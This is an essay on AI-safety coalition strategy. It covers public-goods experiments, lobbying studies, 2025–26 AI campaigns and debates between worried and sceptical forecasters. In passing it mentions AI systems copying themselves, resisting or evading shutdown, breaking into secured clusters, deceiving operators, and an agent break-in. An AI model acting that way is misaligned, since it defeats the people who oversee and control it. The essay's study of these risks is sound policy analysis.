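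The evidence that exclusion radicalises people is weaker. Among critics of COVID-19 containment policies, those who felt excluded also tended to be more radical. Exclusion may have radicalised them, or friends and colleagues may have started avoiding them because of their views. This correlation is weak evidence that sceptics of AI risk will become militant if a campaign leaves them out. If they think the danger is negligible, they may simply continue their research.

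### Free riders are not dissenters

Most of the players the students expelled had contributed too little. When a group in the Bonn game expels a player who contributes nothing, the others lose nothing directly, because the pot is as big as before. But if it expels someone who contributes 6 tokens, each of the others loses 3.6 tokens a round. The public-goods experiments therefore support expelling members who don't do their share, whatever they believe, but not expelling useful members because of their reasons for taking part. A computer scientist who thinks extinction unlikely, for example, may be willing to do more for an incident-reporting law than most people who fear extinction.

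Expulsion also works only if the expelled person loses something. In these games, the group could cut people off from the pot. Cinyabuguma and colleagues say that this remedy doesn't apply to goods like clean air or national defence, which a group can't stop anyone from enjoying. A lower risk of catastrophe is much more like clean air than like the pot. If several AI companies agree to pause and expel one that keeps building, the expelled company will still benefit from the others' restraint, and it can win their customers too. The other companies would need something else to withhold, such as access to chips or shared research.

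A campaign has the same difficulty, since a law it helps pass also protects the people it expelled. It can still deny them money, jobs, publicity and the company of its members. Losing these may matter a great deal to a young researcher but hardly at all to a tenured professor, so the threat of exclusion will tend to silence the people with the least power but not the most influential sceptics.

The expelled players also had no way to retaliate. In the first experiment they could only play among themselves, and in Bonn they could do nothing at all. A scientist whom a coalition rejects can write to newspapers or advise a senator who opposes the bill. The experiments with noise and hot sauce let people retaliate, and on average they did, but there was no common project that could suffer as a result. So the economists measured what a group gains from exclusion only when the excluded were harmless,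 and the psychologists, who studied how the excluded behave, did not measure those gains.

None of these researchers studied a coalition on AI, and most of them excluded strangers at random or for being stingy. It is still reasonable to expect a rejected sceptic to mind and to be less inclined to help the people who rejected her, but it is much less certain that she will actively oppose them. The worked trade-off between focused and broad coalitions was based on the assumption that people like her might cut a focused coalition's chance of success from 10% to 5%. The experiments make some loss plausible, but they don't show whether it would be five percentage points or a tenth of one. The size of the loss probably depends more on whether any senator is willing to listen to her than on how hurt she feels.

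## Whether broad coalitions on AI have achieved more

Unlike the students in the public-goods games, who only had to satisfy one another, campaigners have to persuade outsiders, usually legislators. An alliance of unlikely partners might impress a politician who would ignore any one of them, but it might also be slow, quarrelsome and vague. Political scientists have tested this with records of ordinary lobbying, which are much more plentiful than records of AI campaigns.

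### What diverse lobbying coalitions win

Most bills in the US Congress die because no committee ever takes them up. Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, examined which kinds of support get a committee to take up a bill. He studied 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, using records from the nonprofit MapLight of which organisations supported or opposed each one. MapLight also labelled every organisation with its industry or cause.

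Lorenz measured diversity by counting the different industries or causes on each side of a bill and subtracting the opponents' total from the supporters'. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. A bill scoring one standard deviation above average was about 9 percentage points more likely to get a committee's attention than a bill scoring one standard deviation below. Their scores differ by about 18 industries or causes, so adding one or two partners has a small effect.

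Having more organisations didn't help by itself. The same comparison for the number of supporters minus opponents gave a fall of about 11 points, although the version Lorenz published in 2020 found little association either way. His coefficients imply that when one more organisation joins a bill whose supporters already outnumber its opponents, the odds of committee attention rise by about 2% if it represents a new industry or cause, and fall by about 1% if it is another of the same kind. This ignores any campaign money the newcomer brings, which had no clear effect. A letter already signed by three AI safety groups would therefore gain more from its first nurses' union than from a fourth safety group.

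In the worked example comparing focused and broad coalitions, breadth was assumed to raise the chance of success from 10% to 40%. If breadth added only 9 points, the chance would be 19%, and the broad coalition would do better only if more than half of the measure's value survived the bargaining, instead of more than a quarter. This correction is rough, because getting through committee is not the same as becoming law, but it weakens the case for broad coalitions.

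Lorenz thinks committee chairs use the diversity of a bill's supporters as a clue to whether it will pass. Chairs don't want to spend their limited time on bills that will fail later, and a bill with varied supporters has backers in many legislators' districts. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, he adds that the clue matters more when different parties control Congress and the White House, because a bill then has to satisfy a wider range of people. One party controlled both in 2025 and 2026, when most of the AI campaigns took place.

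He illustrates the point with two Republican bills from 2017. The bill to replace Obamacare had much more diverse opponents than supporters, and it failed. The tax bill had more opponents than supporters, but its supporters were more diverse, and it passed. Two bills can't prove much, especially since the health bill was also far less popular with Republican senators than the tax bill.

Diversity can also hurt a coalition's chances. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions were more likely than coalitions of similar organisations to get the policy they wanted on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less likely on quieter issues. Junk argues that politicians worry about a backlash when many groups are watching, and that partners under pressure have a stronger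 reason to stop arguing. On a quiet issue, the partners still have the trouble of working together but gain less from it.

If that applies to AI, a campaign might want as many allies as possible when the fight is over whether states may regulate AI at all, but only a few when it is over how auditors should test models. But Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, found the opposite pattern in nearly 350 rules proposed by US federal agencies. The agencies tended to accept recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, and coalitions had more influence when few people were paying attention. Perhaps officials who write rules want technical advice, while politicians want protection from angry voters. Dwidar also found no advantage for bipartisan coalitions, the kind some AI campaigners are proudest of building.

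### Popular measures attract diverse supporters

None of these researchers could assign coalitions to bills at random. A popular bill will attract many kinds of supporters and will probably do well anyway, so a diverse coalition can seem to help even when it has no effect. In this invented example, 60% of popular bills and 10% of unpopular ones pass, whoever supports them.

| | Diverse supporters | Similar supporters |
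| --- | --- | --- |
| Popular bills | 80 bills, 48 pass | 20 bills, 12 pass |
| Unpopular bills | 20 bills, 2 pass | 80 bills, 8 pass |
| All bills | 50% pass | 20% pass |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that diverse support more than doubles a bill's chances.

Lorenz accounted for several other explanations, including how many groups lobbied, how evenly matched the sides were, how many legislators sponsored the bill, and whether the main sponsor sat on the committee or belonged to the majority party. He also considered whether bills attract diverse supporters because they are already advancing, and argued that nobody had shown that late arrivals consistently take the supporters' side. That is reasonable, but without a direct measure of public opinion he could not rule out popularity as an explanation. MapLight also covered only about a fifth of bills, disproportionately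 prominent ones.

The lobbying research makes it plausible that varied partners help a coalition, probably modestly. It offers little evidence about partners who disagree about whether a danger exists. That differs from a disagreement about money, which a hospital and an insurer can have while each accepts that the other's main concern is real.

### Four AI coalitions

Four coalitions that formed between spring 2025 and summer 2026 were broad in different ways. The last column includes only changes in the law that followed directly from the coalition's actions.

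| Coalition | Who took part | Request | Who stayed out | Change in law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | State officials from both parties, unions, child-safety groups, musicians, right-wing populists, AI safety groups | Remove the moratorium from a federal bill | The largest technology companies, which lobbied for it | The Senate removed it |
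| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, religious leaders, former officials, actors, media figures | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | The heads of the leading AI companies | None |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Unions, churches, conservative media figures, progressive groups, AI researchers | More than 30 principles | AI companies, which the organisers didn't invite | None |
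| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI company employees | The means to slow AI development if risks require it | Most of their colleagues | None |

### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Technology companies said fifty different sets of rules would hold them back.

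The opponents gave very different reasons. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wanted to go on enforcing laws against deepfakes and other abuses. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the federal government taking away their states' powers. Child-safety groups worried about chatbots, and musicians about software that copies their voices. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that it was dangerous to tie the states' hands. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made much the same argument in the *New York Times*.

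This is a nearly pure example of what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Nobody had to agree on whether AI threatens children, musicians, states' rights or the human species, because the same amendment protected every state law at once. A computer scientist who thinks the extinction risk is negligible could have joined on equal terms with someone who expects extinction within the decade.

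Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with a large music industry, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some laws on children and on people's voices and likenesses. She withdrew a day later, saying that Congress should pass its own protections before it blocked state laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause.

The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Cruz voted for the amendment once he knew he had lost, and other senators who had been content with the moratorium presumably did the same. The opponents needed only 51 votes, so if all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to remove the clause, four Republicans were enough.

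The public record can't show whether the moratorium would have survived without AI safety groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode both lobbied against it, and such groups could supply full-time AI policy staff, which a musicians' association or a governor's office usually can't. But Blackburn said she opposed it to protect children and artists, and the governors said they were defending the powers of the states. They would have had the same objections if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence. The safety groups may still have helped these opponents find one another and notice the clause in time.

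However, the safety groups probably couldn't have won alone, judging by the veto of California's Senate Bill 1047 the year before. The comparison is imperfect, because the bill's supporters were trying to enact a law, while the moratorium's opponents were trying to block one.

The victory did have practical results. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The House's moratorium would have made much of this unenforceable. Three advocacy groups sponsored the new bill and Anthropic endorsed it, a much smaller alliance than the broad coalition that had protected states' ability to regulate AI by defeating the moratorium.

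The moratorium's supporters kept opposing state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. If Leicht is right about why safety groups rejected the Great American AI Act, the alliance that gave those groups their clearest win also limited their options a year later.

### A ban with almost no reasons attached

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The introduction listed concerns ranging from unemployment and lost civil liberties to extinction, but the proposal didn't depend on any one of them.

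The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. More than 100,000 people later signed.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, understandably did not sign this one, since it asked their companies to stop. Replacing a shared worry with a shared demand therefore brought in a populist broadcaster but lost the people who could have carried out the demand immediately.

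No government has enacted the ban. The Sanders and Casar bill of September 2026 would do so, but it is only a proposal, and Sanders already feared extinction from AI. The statement may have made a ban easier for politicians to discuss, which would be an achievement, but signatures are poor evidence of it because signing takes little effort and most signatories have no vote in a legislature and no authority over a laboratory.

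### Ninety people in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute's next attempt was slower and more elaborate. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel, Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, an article for the technology site The Verge. Guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump.

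The Institute had already held a trial meeting in Manhattan and several drafting workshops. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the draft although she couldn't attend the conference. The guests had some say over the aims, which is more than most signatories of an open letter get, but the Institute chose the guests and the subject and wrote the preamble itself.

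They deliberately left out the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Institute's work on the future of AI, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such events because of their size and money. The Institute had taken the opposite approach in 2017, when it drew up AI principles whose supporters included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. One of the broadest political coalitions yet formed on AI therefore started without the people whose conduct it wanted to change. This probably made agreement easier, because criminal penalties for AI executives would have been harder to agree on if those executives had taken part.

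Agreement did come quickly. Even the least popular principle was approved by 94% of those present, or all but about five of the 90 people. Joe Allen of Humans First, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, was surprised at how soon people agreed that AI alone shouldn't control lethal weapons, that companies shouldn't exploit children's emotional attachments, and that AI systems shouldn't become legal persons. But high approval was to be expected, because the host had invited people who were already fed up with the technology companies.

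The organisers published the result on 4 March. Dawn counts 34 principles and the Institute counts 33, probably because the draft in Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists one of them, on honesty about what AI systems can do, twice. Some principles are specific enough to turn into law:

- clear labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work
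- tests of chatbots, before release, for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts
- criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm
- a ban on designing AI systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown

Other principles in the declaration are closer to "AI should be safe". One is that the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly", but the text doesn't specify whether this means taxes, wages or cheaper goods, and Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America might disagree about that. The declaration also omits whether federal law should override state AI laws, the most contested question in Congress at the time. Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so any of them can support the declaration and later oppose a bill based on it.

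One principle repeats the Institute's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, in nearly the same words as the October statement. The preamble mentions jobs, privacy, democracy, childhood and faith, but not extinction. People who fear extinction thus got their main measure into the text without requiring anyone else to endorse their main reason for it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, signed. In 2023 she had criticised Hinton for treating AI's present harms as less serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who worry about that prospect, also signed. This is good evidence that such people will sign the same text when it is about measures, and somewhat weaker evidence that they will work together afterwards.

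Even the list of supporters can be wrong. Nguyen's article originally named the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as a signatory because the Institute had said it was one. Only the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, had signed. The difference would matter to politicians who want to know how many workers support a declaration.

The Institute also had a poll in which, Nguyen reports, even the least popular principle had 69% support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the coalition's website, reports that when voters were offered a general choice between human control and fast development with light regulation, 80% preferred control and 10% preferred speed. Control was the choice of 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters. The organisers wrote both options, which usually helps the side they prefer. But if the principles really were this popular beforehand, they would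 have attracted diverse supporters without much help, which is the same difficulty as with the lobbying studies.

It is hard to find a law that changed because of the pro-human declaration. The Institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), mentions an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million in five states. Five days after the declaration, the Institute announced that Florida's governor had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. This is a concrete result, but the declaration is unlikely to have caused it in only five days.

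Humans First shows how hard such an alliance is to maintain once people have to do more than sign. Allen and an organiser who had made his name in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement helped launch the group at a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that a month later the group announced it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", led by the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer. Before that, its organisers had stressed that it was nonpartisan while its social media accounts were full of Trump supporters, Spitfire News reported. Left-wing members of the audience would have had good reason to wonder whether the invitation was sincere.

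The group had also lobbied for a Florida bill to stop children from using companion chatbots without a parent's permission. The bill passed the state senate, but the speaker of the lower house refused to hold a vote. Some opponents were not allies of the industry but objected to the software that would check users' ages. Almost everyone in New Orleans could agree that companies mustn't exploit children, but legislators also have to specify how websites will identify them.

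Coalitions may achieve more when the partners have worked together before. In California's legislature, groups representing racial minorities gained from coalitions that were both large and diverse only when they had a history of cooperating with their partners. The New Orleans guests were mostly strangers, so the declaration might produce results later, if the same people go on to write bills together.

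### Employees who ask for brakes

Pacing the Frontier, the July 2026 letter, had only a hundredth as many signatories as the Statement on Superintelligence, but they were people the companies needed. When an AI company is urged to slow down, it is harder for it to ignore the engineers who train its models than to ignore an actor, particularly if a rival would gladly hire those engineers.

The letter's signatories came from a narrow group, but their reasons for signing could vary fairly widely. The letter asks for the means to slow down if the risks require it. An employee who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible could want those means in case of large-scale hacking, or could expect that nobody would ever need to use them. This makes the letter easy to sign, but it leaves the hardest question, which risks would be serious enough, for later.

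OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed some of their training in the months after the letter, but each gave its own security reasons. The break-in by OpenAI's agents, in the same month as the letter, would have worried managers even without the letter. The letter may have given more influence to people inside the companies who already wanted a pause. It led to no law, and neither pause gives the signatories the lasting ability to slow the whole industry that they asked for.

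### What embarrassing allies cost

A bigger coalition has more members who might do something embarrassing. The most relevant experiments are by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, who in 2022 tested the radical flank effect on 2,772 American adults. They ran two experiments online, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied what participants learned about another faction of the same movement, which might have radical demands or use radical tactics such as violence or destroying property.

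Participants supported the moderate group more when the other faction used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical demands alone didn't produce this effect. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that calls for a total ban would make an incident-reporting law look mild.

There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, working with Social Change Lab, surveyed the same people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the motorway around London in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. Radical groups don't necessarily benefit, since Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protest lowers support for the movement that uses it.

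In all this research, people could tell the moderates from the radicals because the groups had different names. Animal rights and climate change were also familiar subjects. Someone who first hears about AI risk through a news report of violence has no moderate group in mind for comparison.

The two best-known embarrassments in the AI safety movement both blurred the line between moderate organisations and radical speakers. John Sherman's remarks about burning down laboratories surfaced while he worked for the Center for AI Safety, so readers couldn't contrast him with the organisation. The Center made the difference visible again by parting with him, but it lost an experienced communicator.

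PauseAI had a similar problem after the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, because the suspect had reportedly used its public chat server. Condemning the attack was right, and it was also the obvious way for PauseAI to show that it was separate from the attacker. We don't know whether the public saw them as separate. Finding out would have required asking the same people about PauseAI before and after the attack, as Ostarek and colleagues did with the motorway protests.

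Neither episode is evidence against broad coalitions. A rule admitting only people who fear extinction would have let Sherman in, and anyone can post on an open chat server, whatever the group's official aims. The episodes support rules about conduct, such as a ban on violent language and a public list of who speaks for the organisation, which would be useful to broad and narrow coalitions alike.

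Members of a broad coalition may dislike each other's politics and object to the association, a problem that focused coalitions mostly avoid. A teacher might ask why her union's president signed the same statement as Steve Bannon, and one of Bannon's listeners might ask why he signed alongside the union. Junk counts damage to reputation among the ordinary drawbacks of working with dissimilar partners. A one-day event or a signature limits the damage because each side can say that it agreed only about AI, which is harder to say after sharing an office for a year.

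### Why it is easier to block than to write

Of the four coalitions, only the moratorium's opponents have so far changed what became law. Four cases can't settle whether breadth helps, particularly since nobody ran a focused campaign on the same questions at the same time. The focused campaigns don't have an impressive record of national legislation either. But the pattern fits a simple difference between the coalitions' tasks.

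Writing a measure takes more agreement than blocking one, because partners have to agree on every provision that matters rather than only on opposing the measure. Suppose four partners are negotiating a bill with five disputed provisions, and each partner has a 90% chance of accepting any given provision. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all four accept all five is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With two partners it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real partners would do better because they bargain, but they do so by weakening or dropping provisions, and people who fear extinction could lose the part they care about.

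American institutions also make it easier to block a law than to pass one. The moratorium's opponents needed 51 senators to pass one amendment. Supporters of an ordinary bill usually need 60 senators to end debate, then a majority in the House and the president's signature. Lorenz points out that groups that like the current law have an advantage whenever new legislation is hard to pass.

Most people who want rules on advanced AI, however, want to change the current law, which lets companies go on building more powerful systems. Blocking bills can only stop the law from getting worse. The evidence is fairly good that these people should accept any ally in blocking a bill, including those who think the risk of extinction is negligible. The evidence is much weaker on whom they should invite to help write the law they want, and the Californian example suggests that a small group may sometimes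 do that better. A sceptic who helped to defeat the moratorium might still be useful at that stage, but the group would first have to find out which provisions she could accept.

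## Whether talks with people who think the risk negligible produce agreement

The simplest way to find out which provisions a sceptic could accept is to ask her. People who fear extinction usually also hope to change her mind, and some want to test their arguments on a clever person who doesn't believe them. In three well-documented exchanges since 2023, hardly anyone changed their mind, but one exchange still produced a list of measures that both sides supported.

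### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on various dangers estimated the chances of disaster by 2100 and then tried to persuade each other, largely without success. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why the disagreement was so persistent, and published the report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", in 2024. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify where and why. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people took part. The 11 in the "concerned" group were all specialists, recommended by other effective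 altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover) by 2100.

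| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Median estimate at the start | about 25% | about 0.1% |
| Median estimate at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups finished almost as far apart as they had started, with one group's median estimate still about 170 times the other's. Participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the gap.

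The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. It wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030, so that people wouldn't have to wait until 2100 for an answer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that settling this question would narrow the gap in risk estimates, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point.

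The sceptics said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would shift their views, whereas theoretical arguments mostly hadn't. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without such a demonstration. Otherwise, the questions most likely to change the concerned group's views were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and whether AI systems actually seek power. Research that resolved one group's doubts would therefore often not change the other's views.

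The wording of the cruxes could also hinder agreement. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that one description of self-copying AI only required copies to restart each other after a shutdown, while another required the system to break into secured private computing clusters. The reader thought the second was much harder and would take a team of human engineers. If an AI managed the first but not the second, each group could claim the evidence supported its side.

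The two groups agreed much more on the last row of the table, which covers extinction, a major fall in population, and very low self-reported wellbeing at any time in the next thousand years. Both also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. They disagreed about how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also expected everything to take longer. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

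Someone who expects humanity to lose control of the future in 2450 has little reason to support a pause in 2026, but she may well support cheaper measures. By the calculation used earlier to explain why a sceptic might join a coalition, removing a 0.12% risk of extinction would be worth about $1.2 trillion. The institute asked participants for probabilities rather than a draft bill, so the study can't show how far they would have agreed on one.

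It was also a hard test of persuasion, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. People with middling views might have moved further. Only 22 people took part, and a different set of specialists might have started with a lower estimate. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, refers in its subtitle to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", which seems fair.

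### How the forecasts fared

Events have since tested some of the shorter-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament. In September 2025 the institute reported that experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated progress in AI. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that occurred, and experts had given about 25%. In 2026 the institute concluded that the median member of a newer expert panel was still underestimating progress.

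This should make the sceptics less confident about how long things will take, but it isn't direct evidence about extinction. A forecaster could be badly wrong about when AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad, as most were, and still be right that a system able to win one won't kill anybody. The institute found no clear relationship between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and how much long-term risk they saw.

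Superforecasters are more sceptical than experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried than the experts in the institute's 2026 survey of disasters far smaller than extinction. A campaign would therefore probably find allies among them if it invited them to discuss disasters with at least 50 deaths instead of extinction.

### What two rival forecasts have in common

In April 2025 two groups published widely read and very different accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research, which greatly speeds up progress and soon leads to superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change, with economic growth like that from earlier technologies.

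That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the world quickly, but they accept that it can do harm. They have written about accidents, misuse and growing inequality, and treat a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as a speculative risk. Working with them is therefore an easier test of cooperation than working with someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary.

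The five writers agreed on several points about AI itself:

- AI will behave like a normal technology until it becomes roughly as capable as people at everything, but if that happened soon, the result would not be normal.
- AI systems will probably get top marks on most existing benchmarks soon.
- They may nevertheless go on failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
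- Nobody has solved alignment.

They also thought people should not let AI make important decisions or run critical systems by itself. In their view, developers should disclose more about their work and submit to independent audits, and governments should build the expertise to follow what the industry is doing and watch for any company secretly using AI to rapidly improve its own AI. The five still thought it generally good for ordinary AI to spread through the economy.

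The two sides can support most of these measures for different reasons. Kapoor and the others note that AI still makes mistakes in unusual cases, which is reason enough to keep it away from a power station. *AI 2027* might put more weight on the risk that the system would deceive its operators, but that risk would justify the same rule.

The least obvious agreement is on banning secret attempts to make AI improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to improve itself explosively, so banning unmonitored attempts would have very few drawbacks in the world they expect. People will often agree to forbid something they think won't happen, so proposing such bans is a useful way to look for common ground. They may reconsider when they learn what enforcement requires, such as inspectors inside laboratories or limits on who may own chips.

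The essay does not resolve the biggest disagreements. The five still differ on how soon AI could match people at everything and whether automated research would lead to superintelligence. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, preferring to make society more resilient to misuse. An *AI 2027* author who wants to control who can build the most capable systems would therefore disagree with them about what the law should be, as well as about forecasts.

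Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find, and say that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. Splitting the difference wouldn't help. If one side expects superintelligence in five years and the other doesn't expect it for many decades, neither side's reasons would support a compromise date of 2050.

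A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. People could argue about whether today's AI agents qualify, but this test can be checked much sooner than most of the cruxes in the 2023 study.

The measures are still quite general. The five didn't have to decide what an auditor may demand or what happens to a company that fails an audit. Stix and Maas's warning about agreements that hide a disagreement applies, although "independent audits" is much more specific than "responsible AI". The essay gives a group of legislators a reasonable agenda, but they would have to negotiate the details.

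### Agreeing on a pause, or on how fast AI is moving

An interview by Liron Shapira, who hosts the programme Doom Debates and fears extinction himself, shows that agreement can be partial. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, says he supports a pause, though he is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence. He fears that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and that the public will become feeble and dependent.

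Casper would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. If the creators are the problem, helping them control their systems could make it worse. Shapira, who thinks the alignment teams aren't doing enough, begged him not to add this to the argument. A coalition for a pause could include both men only if it said nothing about alignment research or left members free to campaign on opposite sides.

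Shapira had the reverse experience with Prakash Narayanan (a different Narayanan), a podcaster and former investment banker. They agreed about how quickly AI is advancing. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira reports that Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". Narayanan argues that no single system will be able to take control of the future, because AI will develop in a competitive market where somebody has to pay for every data centre.

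The same guest gives a 5% chance that people will have discarded every human body for silicon by 2050. Many people who fear extinction would count that as extinction. So part of this disagreement is about which futures are bad, and more evidence about AI wouldn't resolve that part. It would help to ask people what they mean by "doom" before asking how likely it is.

### A challenge to debate, and the letters that followed

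Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander should have found it easier to talk than most people on opposite sides of this question. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, wrote in 2021 that a typical essay by Alexander was better reasoned and wittier than 99% of newspaper opinion pieces (Pinker (2021), in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*). Alexander had once defended reading Pinker even if half his arguments were false, saying that a thinker who offers arguments you wouldn't have come up with is doing you a service (quoted in *Steven Pinker*, a page of collected quotations).

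But Pinker had also been scathing about people who fear AI. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that they share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, both of which Alexander has belonged to.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander publicly challenged Pinker to a debate. He wrote that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in front of someone who would push back. He also accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, including claims that people fear AI because they are male and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

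Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later, writing that formal debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reduce a complicated subject to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He apologised for any unintended offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and denied calling him names. But he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, and said that an attack on an idea shouldn't be confused with an attack on a person.

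His first argument was that people who predict doom wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity, which rises from animals through dull and clever humans to a machine that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also argued that the best-known scenario, in which an AI destroys humanity to make more paperclips, confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate, since an AI could be extremely good at solving problems without having that drive.

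According to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

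Alexander soon replied that he needed no complicated philosophy, only the observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. At some point, he said, they will pass humans. He reminded Pinker that they had disagreed about this before. Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker had been more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. Later models stopped making many of those blunders.

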